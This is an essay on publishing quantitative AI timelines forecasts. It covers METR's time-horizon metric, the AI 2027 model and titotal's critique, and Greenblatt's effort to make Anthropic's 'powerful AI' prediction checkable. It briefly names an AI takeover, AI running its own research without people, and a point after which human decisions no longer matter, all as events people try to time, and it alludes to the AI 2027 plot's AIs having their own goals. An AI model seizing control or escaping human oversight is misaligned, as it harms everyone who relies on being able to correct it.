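# Publishing Quantitative Forecasts of AI Progress and Inviting Criticism of Them

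## What a published AI forecast contains and how the practice grew

A quantitative forecast of AI progress is a numerical prediction about the future of artificial intelligence, usually a probability or a spread of probabilities over dates. Many are timelines forecasts, which estimate when AI will reach a named level of ability, such as doing all the coding at an AI company. Since 2020 a small group of researchers, most of them at nonprofits, has published such forecasts with their models, assumptions and often code, while saying openly that the models are flawed. The best-documented case is the timelines forecast published with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025.

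Most public predictions about AI are less precise than a quantitative forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted in their introduction to *AI 2027* that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do almost everything) within five years. Such predictions give a date but usually no probability, and they don't define the outcome precisely enough for anyone to check later whether it happened.

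Expert surveys do better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes one that asked experts for the year by which each of 32 specific milestones had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. The answers are probability forecasts of fairly definite events, but the median of many answers comes with no chain of assumptions that a critic could dispute. The answers also depend heavily on the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations.

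A forecast written as a story gives reasons and causes, but the more detail it contains, the less likely it is to come true as written. Eli Lifland, a member of the *AI 2027* team, said in an August 2026 AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team saw perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of AIs having the particular goals they have in the plot.

An explicit forecast has a defined event, probabilities and a stated model. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive, and defines the event in enough detail to make it checkable. To meet the definition, an AI company must be able to use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The forecast is conditional on there being no large catastrophe, no government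 or voluntary slowdown, and no serious disruption of supply chains.

### Parameters, medians and simulation

Suppose that at the start of 2030 the best AI scores 20 points on an exam with a pass mark of 80, and a forecaster wants to predict when an AI will first pass. The score has to double twice, so the forecaster's model is that the wait equals twice the doubling time. The doubling time is a parameter, an input to the model that the forecaster sets using data or judgement. This forecaster is unsure of it and assigns a probability of 40% to six months, 30% to one year and 30% to three years. The model then gives a 40% probability that an AI first passes in 2031, 30% in 2032 and 30% in 2036.

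The mode, or most likely date, is 2031. The median is 2032, the year the cumulative probability passes one half. AI timelines tend to be lopsided in this way because the event can come at most a few years earlier than expected but decades later. A forecaster can therefore name one year as the most likely and still expect the event to come later. For the *AI 2027* team, 2027 was the modal year and their medians were somewhat later, as Kokotajlo and colleagues explained in a note added in November 2025.

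A model with one parameter and three possible values can be worked out by hand. Real models have many parameters, most of them with a continuous range, so forecasters use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each parameter, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast is the distribution of those dates. Lifland and Jurkovic used 5,000 runs at a time to measure how changes to their model moved the median. They stated most ranges as 80% intervals, which leave a 10% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 10% chance that it lies above.

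The range of results from a simulation reflects only the uncertainties that forecasters included in it. When every run assumes that the exam score will keep doubling, all of them will be wrong if it stops. Forecasters therefore often add an all-things-considered forecast, which is their overall view after adjusting for what the model leaves out.

### From brains to benchmarks

Early forecasts of AI progress compared computers with brains. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations a brain performs per second and asked when computers would match that rate. The inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil did much the same around 2000.

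Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, rebuilt the idea with probabilities. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution.) Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, spread probability over several guesses at the computation needed to train such a system with 2020 methods. Most of the guesses were tied to a biological quantity, such as the computation a brain performs. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra put 10% of the probability on every guess being much too low. Cotra then projected better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets to estimate, for each year, the chance that the biggest affordable training run would be big enough. The result was roughly a 15% chance of TAI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, as Cotra recalled in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. The median was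 2090 under Cotra's conservative settings and 2040 under the aggressive ones, according to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

Cotra released the work as a draft in a shared folder, with the model in Python. In the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the estimates were in flux and that there might well be errors. She asked readers for feedback and asked them not to post the key charts on Facebook or Twitter.

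Tom Davidson, also working for Open Philanthropy, extended the framework in 2023. In Cotra's model, algorithms and hardware improved at a steady rate regardless of what AI could do. Davidson let spending rise as AI became more valuable and let AI take over part of AI research, which makes the forecast date earlier. GATE, from the research institute Epoch AI, kept the same starting point and also modelled automation. The *AI 2027* forecast and its successor, the AI Futures Model, extended trends in measured AI performance instead of using the brain as a reference point.

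| Published | Forecast | Event | Central date at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988, revised 1999 | Moravec | AGI | 2010, then 2040 |
| About 2000 | Kurzweil | AGI | Late 2020s |
| 2020 | Cotra, biological anchors | Transformative AI | About 2050 |
| 2023 | Davidson, takeoff model | AI able to do all cognitive tasks as well as a professional | About 2040 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI, GATE | AGI | 2034 |
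| April 2025 | Lifland and Jurkovic, timelines forecast | Superhuman coder | 2027 to 2032 from the models, 2028 to 2033 all things considered |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model | Superhuman coder | 2032 with Lifland's parameters |

These are past forecasts of different events, so their dates do not form a single series. A superhuman coder is much narrower than transformative AI and should arrive first. Some of the older models also produce quite different dates with newer data. Computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and with those inputs corrected, the 2023 model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

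### The time horizon

The trend that made the change of method possible comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring an AI by the length of the tasks it can do, based on how long they take a skilled human. The shortest of its 170 tasks take seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. One of the longest, at eight hours, is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies many times over. The researchers timed professionals attempting most of the tasks and had each AI attempt each task about eight times.

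The authors then fitted a curve for each AI:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time for the task, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and equals one half at zero. The AI therefore succeeds half the time when $t$ equals $h$, so $h$ is its 50% time horizon. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled about every seven months. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter and grew at about the same pace.

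A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long the AI works, and it does not mean the AI can do every two-hour job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, who can be much slower than people familiar with it. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software fixes, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

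The time horizon is also an estimate that depends on the fitted curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute the overall exponential growth.

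Recent models have since come close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. *Time Horizon 1.1* records that METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in horizons at about tenfold a year on the new estimates, up from about threefold before 2024. By March, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had reported that correcting a single modelling mistake lowered recent results by up to 20%. In May METR added the last point on the plot, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the current tasks.

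### The AI 2027 timelines forecast

*AI 2027* was the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be readable. It came with five supplements, which covered computing power, timelines, takeoff (the speed of progress once coding is automated), AI goals and security. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander credited the supplements with turning a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution and complained that many readers had missed them.

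Lifland wrote the timelines supplement with Nikola Jurkovic, and forecasters from the company FutureSearch supplied independent estimates. The page linked to the simulation code. AI Futures Project's *About Us* says that hundreds of people reviewed the scenario before release. The group reported in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that almost a million people visited the site in its first weeks. The encyclopedia article *AI Futures Project* says that Vice President J. D. Vance reportedly read the scenario.

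The plot's timing followed Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, rather than the published forecast, and moving it by a year or two would have required a great deal of rewriting. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines work came late and served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

It contains two methods. One, time-horizon extension, continues METR's trend until the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used a central doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between the long-run trend and the faster recent one. They disagreed widely about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's central value was six working weeks, while Lifland's was ten working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, because METR's tidy tasks are much easier than real work.

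With Lifland's central values, getting from 15 minutes to ten working years, or 20,000 hours, takes about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they take about six years and end in 2031. Lifland also gave a 45% probability to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the doublings end in 2028. The model then adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have their models before the public does. It also assumes that AI speeds up AI research along the way. With all central values, the full model gave September 2028 for exponential growth and January 2027 for superexponential growth. Together, the judgements about whether growth is superexponential and how much AI helps with its own development move the forecast by more than four years.

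The other method, benchmarks and gaps, starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks on which METR has timed humans. The forecasters first estimated when an AI would match the best human results on it, and a curve fitted to past scores gave 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

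| Gap still to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take humans about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

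The simulation draws a value for each gap, adds them up, and shortens the total to account for AI accelerating the research. Some entries rest on price data or benchmark trends. Others are close to guesses. Lifland's interval for the feedback gap ran from 0.8 to 45 months, and Jurkovic called the corresponding number mostly intuitive. But the layout shows where the forecasters disagree. FutureSearch's medians add up to about 75 months and Lifland's to 42, and most of the difference comes from feedback, codebases and the catch-all last row.

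Lifland's median was August 2027 using the trend and December 2028 using the gaps, the method Lifland trusted more. FutureSearch's median using the gaps was 2032. FutureSearch endorsed the method in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* as better than "vibe-based" forecasting but conceded that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor. All three parties allowed for this in their all-things-considered medians, which were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch. Lifland's 80% interval ran from 2026 to beyond 2050.

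Outside critics, including the pseudonymous writer titotal, soon found faults in the model. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which still relies on METR's trend but assumes much less help from AI before coding is fully automated. Its median date for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old model's, and more of that shift came from better modelling than from new evidence about AI.

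## Deciding whether to publish a forecast known to be flawed

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines forecast. Most of it dealt with faults in the model, but titotal also objected to people making life decisions based on such work. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) admitted several of the faults but maintained that they had been right to publish. That exchange and other readers' comments included most of the arguments for and against publishing a flawed forecast.

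The arguments concern whether to build a model, whether to publish it and whether to promote it. These are separate decisions, and a good reason to build a model can be a poor reason to promote it.

### The authors' case for publishing

Lifland starts from the premise that people already make decisions that depend on when AGI arrives. Law school costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career, so it is a worse choice if AGI is near. A student who puts the chance of AGI before graduation at 10% can weigh that risk and enrol anyway. A student who enrols after dismissing AGI as too speculative has implicitly assumed that it is far away, and someone who avoids all costly commitments because the future is uncertain has implicitly assumed that it could be close.

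Lifland lists five things that a person could base such a decision on, roughly from best to worst:

1. an explicit quantitative model
2. an intuitive adjustment to a model's output
3. a probability taken straight from intuition
4. some thought about timelines, without numbers
5. no thought about timelines at all

Lifland relies mainly on models and adjustments to them, but considers intuitive probabilities good enough when a decision is too small to justify a model or too hard to break into parts. Thinking about timelines even without numbers is much better than ignoring them.

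The evidence for this order is uneven. Lifland prefers models to intuition because recent explicit models seemed far better than earlier estimates made mostly by feel, but nobody can check that until AGI arrives. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) gives some indirect support, citing many studies in which experts struggled to beat simple algorithms at estimating probabilities. But these algorithms usually draw on many past cases, which don't exist for AGI, and the *AI 2027* model isn't simple.

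Lifland and Kokotajlo also had reasons to publish that don't depend on anyone acting on the result. One was to show readers of *AI 2027* why the team thought 2027 was plausible. A written model also lets people find exactly where they disagree. Kokotajlo gives the example of a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI, which he thought reached badly wrong conclusions. It included a median estimate that running transformative AI would take between 100 million and 10 billion times as much computation as running GPT-4. Kokotajlo could dispute that number, and the two had a productive exchange about it.

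Publication also lets other people correct a model and build on it. Correcting the faults that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, pointed out, along with a few that the authors found, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder under the time-horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo call revisions of this size normal in a young field, and Tom Davidson's earlier model did move by about a decade once its inputs were corrected. But revisions this large also mean that a reader who trusted the first version could have been far wrong.

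The remaining reason is that a model makes predictions about the years before the event, so forecasters can learn from them as they go. With central values and no help from AI itself, the exponential curve in the *AI 2027* forecast reaches a time horizon of 4 hours after 18 months and 64 hours after three years. The superexponential curve reaches about 7 hours and almost 10,000 hours on the same dates. Measurements can therefore show which curve is closer to the truth before a superhuman coder exists, though not very early. METR's current tasks also stop giving reliable results above 16 hours, which is not long after the curves separate.

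Some evidence suggests that forecasters do update in this way. FutureSearch reports that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their predicted AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier again in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. Most famous people in AI either make no specific predictions or never revise the ones they make, so outsiders can't see how their views change.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also compare *AI 2027* to military wargames about an invasion of Taiwan. Armies prepare better after playing a wargame, even though nobody expects it to predict a war precisely. This comparison is a better defence of the *AI 2027* story than of its dates, because officers can learn from a simulated invasion without estimating what year a real one will happen.

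### titotal's standard and the replies to it

titotal's standard comes from physics. Before anyone acts on a model, it should have a strong conceptual justification or a good fit to existing data, and in titotal's judgement the *AI 2027* model had neither. titotal declined to offer a replacement, on the ground that precise yearly forecasts of AI would "cement overconfidence" and leave people unprepared for something stranger. The advice was to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would go badly wrong if the forecast did.

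Lifland and Kokotajlo answer that nobody can forecast AI with the certainty of physics, and that the alternative to a model is "vibes". They accept the advice about robust plans but say that it can't be followed without some probabilities, because a plan that is robust if AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in the coming decade may be reckless if the chance is 20%. Extreme uncertainty could lead to either number. Someone could treat AGI as equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives 1%, or could give a little weight, say one fifth, to the executives and researchers at AI companies who expect AGI soon, which gives around 20%.

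Some defenders of the forecast go further and argue that inaction is also a bet. People have responded to short timelines by, for example, saving more, moving into AI safety work, and putting off a PhD, a house purchase, or having children. Most of these choices are easy enough to recover from if AGI turns out to be distant, though putting off having children is harder to reverse. In AI policy, the defenders see no safe middle course. Somebody who expects AGI within a few years has reason to join the current administration now, while somebody who expects it in 30 years would do better to build up expertise first. When the best plans differ this much, even rough evidence about when AGI will arrive can be useful.

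Lifland and Kokotajlo had also said, with regret, that their model was the best available. Several commenters thought this irrelevant, because the best model in a weak field may still be too weak to use. One argued that having no formal model would have been better in two cases from economics. Paul Samuelson repeatedly predicted that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff's *Growth in a Time of Debt* helped justify austerity in Europe before other economists corrected an error in its spreadsheet.

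The decision to publish should depend on whether readers would make better decisions with the model than without it, which depends on the readers as well as the model. Neither side's general rule holds in all these cases. "Some model is better than none" is false if people trust the model too much. A ban on acting without strong support also fails, because people without a model still act on guesses nobody has examined.

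A more specific complaint is that the model only reproduces what its authors already believed. Forecasters who set many parameters by hand can, deliberately or not, choose values that give the date they already expected. titotal illustrated this with six curves that each arguably fit the past data on time horizons, but put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. One commenter concluded that if the parameters come from intuition and small changes to them change the forecast a lot, the authors might as well have drawn the graph by hand.

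Lifland and Kokotajlo liked the six curves and said the curves would have fit on their own blog. Lifland also conceded probably having tuned the parameters to some extent, and agreed that the number of parameters was a reason for distrust. But the modelling did change its authors' minds. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's median moved later, to 2028, in significant part because of the model. Lifland's own median moved earlier and then somewhat later. A model that only reproduced their intuitions could not have changed them. However, the shifts were modest, and the only record of what caused them is the authors' own account.

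### When a flawed model adds information

The complaint about restated intuition can be made exact. Suppose that law school is worth 1 unit to a student if AGI arrives after graduation and costs 4 units if it arrives before. With $p$ as the probability that it arrives before, the expected value of enrolling is

$$(1-p) - 4p = 1 - 5p$$

The student should enrol if $p$ is below 20%. Now the student, who starts at 10%, reads about a model that predicts AGI before graduation. Bayes' rule gives the new probability $p'$:

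$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(\text{early prediction} \mid \text{AGI early})}{P(\text{early prediction} \mid \text{AGI late})}$$

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the prediction is as evidence. If the forecasters would have tuned any model until it gave an early date, the prediction is equally likely whether AGI is near or far. The ratio is then 1, and a student who already knew the forecasters' opinion learns nothing from the prediction.

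Suppose instead that the model is poor but not worthless, and would give an early date 60% of the time if AGI is near and 40% of the time if it is far away. The ratio is 1.5, so the student's probability rises from 10% to 14%, and enrolling is still the right choice. A student who started at 15% would end at 21% and should change plans. Weak evidence can change the decisions of people who are already close to switching, so the defenders' argument about AI policy has some merit.

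Overconfidence in the model does more damage. If the first student thinks the model is ten times likelier to make this prediction when AGI is near than when it isn't, the student's probability that AGI is near jumps from 10% to 53%, and the student gives up law school because of evidence that should barely have mattered. A flawed model therefore helps readers who have a fair idea of how flawed it is and can harm those who don't. Publishing test results with the forecast gives readers a way to judge how flawed the model is.

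People can also learn from a model without believing its date. A reader of the *AI 2027* forecast who rejects both superexponential growth and AI's help with its own development can work out roughly how much later the date should be. A commenter who had worked for over a decade on forecasts of new technologies said that people who simply believe the conclusions of such reports tend to do badly, and that, in their experience, the reports are useful for exploring how different assumptions lead to different conclusions. A bad central estimate does little harm to that use because the reader can replace it, but a structural mistake is worse because it corrupts the results whatever assumptions the reader tries.

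### One probability or a range

All of this assumes that the student has a single probability in mind. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, argues that the evidence sometimes can't support a single probability. After weighing many conflicting considerations, a person may have no reason to choose 10% over 15%, or over 30%. DiGiovanni proposes keeping a set of probability distributions instead, and narrowing it only as far as there are reasons to.

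A set of distributions is different from one wide distribution, which the philosopher Toby Ord recommends in *Broad Timelines* (2026). Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. DiGiovanni thinks even this wide distribution can be too precise, because it puts exactly half the probability before a single date.

The difference affects decisions. DiGiovanni uses a rule called maximality, under which one option beats another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If the law student's probabilities run from 5% to 15%, enrolling is worth between 0.25 and 0.75 units, so it beats not enrolling at every probability in the range. If they run from 5% to 40%, enrolling could be worth anything from a gain of 0.75 to a loss of 1. Neither choice then beats the other, and the student should decide on other grounds,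 such as an interest in law.

On this view, weak evidence may not change a decision. DiGiovanni gives the example of someone who can't say whether pausing AI development would raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe. If an open letter in favour of a pause grows from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, that person has slightly more evidence for a pause, but not enough to form a definite view. Similarly, for the student with the wider range, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 moves the range from 5–40% to 7–50%. The 20% threshold is still inside that range, so the poor model has changed the student's beliefs but doesn't help with the choice.

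An obvious objection is that the ends of the range are also arbitrary. DiGiovanni accepts this but argues that two rough limits are less arbitrary than one exact number. Another problem is that a wide range rules out very few actions. DiGiovanni accepts this too for people who want to do the most good over the far future, but blames the ambition of that goal rather than the decision rule. That answer will not satisfy someone who consulted a forecast to help them choose what to do.

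For a publisher, the objection is mainly about the form of the output. Forecasters can run a model on several defensible sets of parameters and show the results side by side without averaging them. Lifland and Jurkovic partly did this by publishing three separate all-things-considered medians, although each was the median of a single precise distribution. Lifland has agreed that nobody can determine the parameters precisely, and values such work for the framework it gives for thinking about timelines. Someone who holds DiGiovanni's view could want the same framework and code, but with ranges as the output.

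### Evidence on what numbers do

Several of these arguments rest on claims about how people handle probabilities, and researchers have tested some of these claims in foreign policy. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good.

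Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether the extra detail in a numerical forecast is real information or noise. They took 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people had made about world events between 2011 and 2015, and rounded the probabilities to coarser scales, such as seven verbal categories or three levels of confidence. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. This result held under different scoring rules and did not depend on short-range questions or extreme probabilities.

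This is good evidence for giving an intuitive probability instead of a vague phrase, but we can learn little about models from it. The questions were about events such as elections and nuclear tests, whose outcomes judges could soon record. DiGiovanni points out that success on such questions doesn't settle how precise anyone should be about something as new as AGI.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports experiments with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 people recruited online. Numerical probabilities made participants less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first. This is direct evidence against the fear that numbers create an illusion of rigour, which would make people readier to act and less interested in further information.

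However, when participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving figures made them more overconfident, especially those who were worst at the task. This lends some support to titotal's warning about overconfidence as it applies to forecasters. Training may reduce the problem. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) studied 1,894 national security officials and found that two minutes of training significantly improved their performance.

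The decision makers in these experiments saw bare probabilities, whereas readers of *AI 2027* found a vivid story, five research supplements and a simulation. titotal worried that casual readers would take the data and graphs as proof of rigour. A probability may make people more cautious when shown alone but less cautious when surrounded by charts. These experiments can't settle this because they tested only bare probabilities.

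### Harms that publication might cause

Deference is the possible harm with the most evidence. In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites that host much of the debate about AI timelines, named the people whose views they relied on most. According to *Deference on AI timelines*, the two most common answers were Ajeya Cotra and the respondent's own judgement, each at least twice as common as any other answer. Kokotajlo was in the next most common group of answers. Anyone could take the survey, so the respondents may not represent even those two websites, and they answered more than two years before *AI 2027* appeared.

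The survey shows that people relied on a few forecasters, which is a problem only if they forget that they did. If five people read Cotra's report and each start saying "around 2050", someone who hears them all may mistake one opinion for five independent ones. One reader of the survey results said that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates had influenced their own view more than the methods would have on a first reading. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* proposes naming the source of a date whenever repeating it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a reply to Ord's essay that people state probabilities close to their own view before adjusting for what other experts think.

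A published model gives a date extra authority, but it also lets people accept one parameter and reject another, which they can't do with a bare opinion.

The claim that forecasts feed a race between AI companies is less well supported. A reader who replied to Ord argued that Anthropic and other companies justify working at the frontier by saying that powerful AI could come soon and that responsible people should be there first. Another reader answered that such companies exist to build AGI and would do so whatever their justification. The companies already thought timelines were short before *AI 2027* came out. Three months earlier, in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A popular forecast could still make governments or investors more eager to compete, but so far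 this is conjecture.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development complain that timelines frighten newcomers and invite quibbles about dates when the case for action is already clear. They say a plan that must change with each new forecast was a bad plan, and that people have dropped promising projects because the benefits would not peak until 2029. Others reply that forecasts with an empirical basis have drawn governments' attention to AI risk. They add that a model can also calm people, because its dates are sometimes later than those given by AI company staff.

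Ord's arithmetic supports the campaigners on the abandoned projects. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five and estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, so a book project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. People who drop such a project mistakenly treat a median as a deadline. Kokotajlo's own distribution for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as Ord reports it, had a median of 2030 but gave a 24% chance that such AI would arrive after the next two American presidential terms. Because these figures are themselves published forecasts, they are a stronger argument against using timelines carelessly than against publishing them.

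A forecast can also change the event it predicts. Lifland and Jurkovic made theirs conditional on no slowdown by governments or companies. If the forecast alarmed a government into imposing one, the condition would fail and nobody could mark the forecast wrong. The condition doesn't cover a speedup, so a forecast that drew money and talent into AI might make the event happen sooner and then look more accurate than it had been. Vice President Vance reportedly read *AI 2027*, so an effect on policy is plausible, but it would be very hard to separate from other influences.

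Many people took *AI 2027* as a prediction for that year, although its authors meant it to illustrate one plausible course of events. If 2027 ends without the events in the story, Ord expects people to dismiss the authors, and perhaps everyone else who warns about AI, as discredited. He worries that this would leave them with less influence if AGI comes later and there is still time to prepare. His argument is not yet backed by observation, but unlike the fear of a race, it has a date by which people can check it.

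### Building, publishing and promoting

Almost nobody in the dispute objects to building models. titotal calls rough toy models a useful intellectual exercise. They can expose inconsistent beliefs, as the *AI 2027* model seems to have done for its authors, and their main drawback is the time they take. That drawback may be serious if AGI is close, because people who spend a year improving a forecast are not spending that year preparing.

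The main reason to publish a flawed forecast is that others can correct it. In this case, outsiders found faults that the team had missed, and the forecast moved by more than two years as a result. Keeping the model private would not have prevented the harms, because the team was going to publish the story anyway. Readers would have seen the same dramatic dates with less to check them against. Johnson, whose criticisms were as severe as titotal's, did not object to publishing models like this one, but wanted the team to put the assumptions that drive the result first and show what happens when those assumptions change.

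Promoting a flawed forecast needs a different justification from publishing one. Checking a model takes a few dozen competent critics, and most of the million people who visited the *AI 2027* website could not have found an error in the forecast's code. These readers are also the least able to judge how much the forecast is worth as evidence, and so the most likely to make the law student's mistake. titotal objected to attaching rough models to a story, presenting them as rigorous research and promoting them on podcasts, and objected even more strongly to people basing life decisions on them.

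Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that many people are too confident that AGI won't come soon, and that *AI 2027* should move them towards "maybe it could happen soon". That message holds after the corrections, since a 30% chance by the end of 2027 would still be a reason to prepare. But it is much weaker than predicting a date, and a campaign could make the same point without relying on the details of a simulation.

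Forecasters can also ask for criticism of a draft before publicizing it, as Cotra did in 2020. The *AI 2027* team released the model and the story together, and titotal's critique came two months later, when the story was already famous. Publishing the model first and waiting for critics would have delayed the story by a few months, a short time compared with the 27 months by which the corrections moved the median.

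## Writing down what is forecast and what is assumed

Critics can correct a forecast only if they know which event it concerns and which assumptions it depends on. In discussions of AI timelines, even the event is often unclear. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) listed six things that people may be timing: the development of an AI with a particular ability, an effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, the point at which AI runs AI research without people, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. Two people who both answer "2030" may have different events in mind and disagree by decades about any one of them.

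### Making a prediction checkable

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. In a blog post about them, it wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, defines the term as an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a person can do through a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. The company that trained it could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

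That is more detail than most executives give, but it doesn't make clear when the prediction would count as wrong. In autumn 2025, Ryan Greenblatt tried to work this out in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and found several ambiguities. A task that "takes weeks" could take a person weeks or take the AI weeks. Amodei's description might be the minimum for powerful AI or the middle of a range. The stated confidence also varied. The blog post said "we expect", the submission said such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and Amodei's essay said they might take much longer. Yet the submission also said powerful AI would arrive before the end of the current administration, which Greenblatt read as a probability of perhaps 80% by January 2029.

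| | Anthropic's wording | Greenblatt's version |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Able to automate AI research, remote scientific research and remote office work |
| Deadline | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Start of July 2027 |
| Probability | "Expect" in one place, "could" in others | About 50% |
| Release to the public | Not specified | Not required |

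In place of the comparison with Nobel Prize winners, Greenblatt listed three kinds of work that the AI would have to be able to take over. It would have to advance AI without human help, at least as fast as human researchers would. In most scientific fields, it would have to do practically all the research that people can do remotely at any one company or laboratory. It would also have to do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. Greenblatt didn't require it to do all of this everywhere at once, because there might not be enough computing power.

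If AI clearly can't do any of these things at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. If it can do only one or two, people could still dispute the result, so Greenblatt named the automation of AI research as the minimum. He chose it partly because staff at AI companies could easily tell whether it had happened. The July deadline is generous, since he took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year.

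Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He had to guess Anthropic's probability, and chose 50%. A single result would do little to discredit a forecaster who gave 50%. If someone starts out thinking that the two views are equally likely to be right, the probability that Anthropic had the better view falls from 50% to 35% if powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, and rises to 89% if it does.

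This is one reason to ask for intermediate predictions, which give several chances to compare the views. Greenblatt's main reason was to find out sooner whether Anthropic was right. If it was, other people needed to know well before 2027 so that they could change their plans. If it was wrong, there was no need to wait until the deadline to learn that.

An intermediate prediction is useful only if it is about something that changes along with the final event. Amodei made one such prediction in March 2025, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt thought that the first part had not come true and that the measure was a poor one anyway. AI was probably already writing most of the code that programmers at Anthropic committed, but staff reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster.

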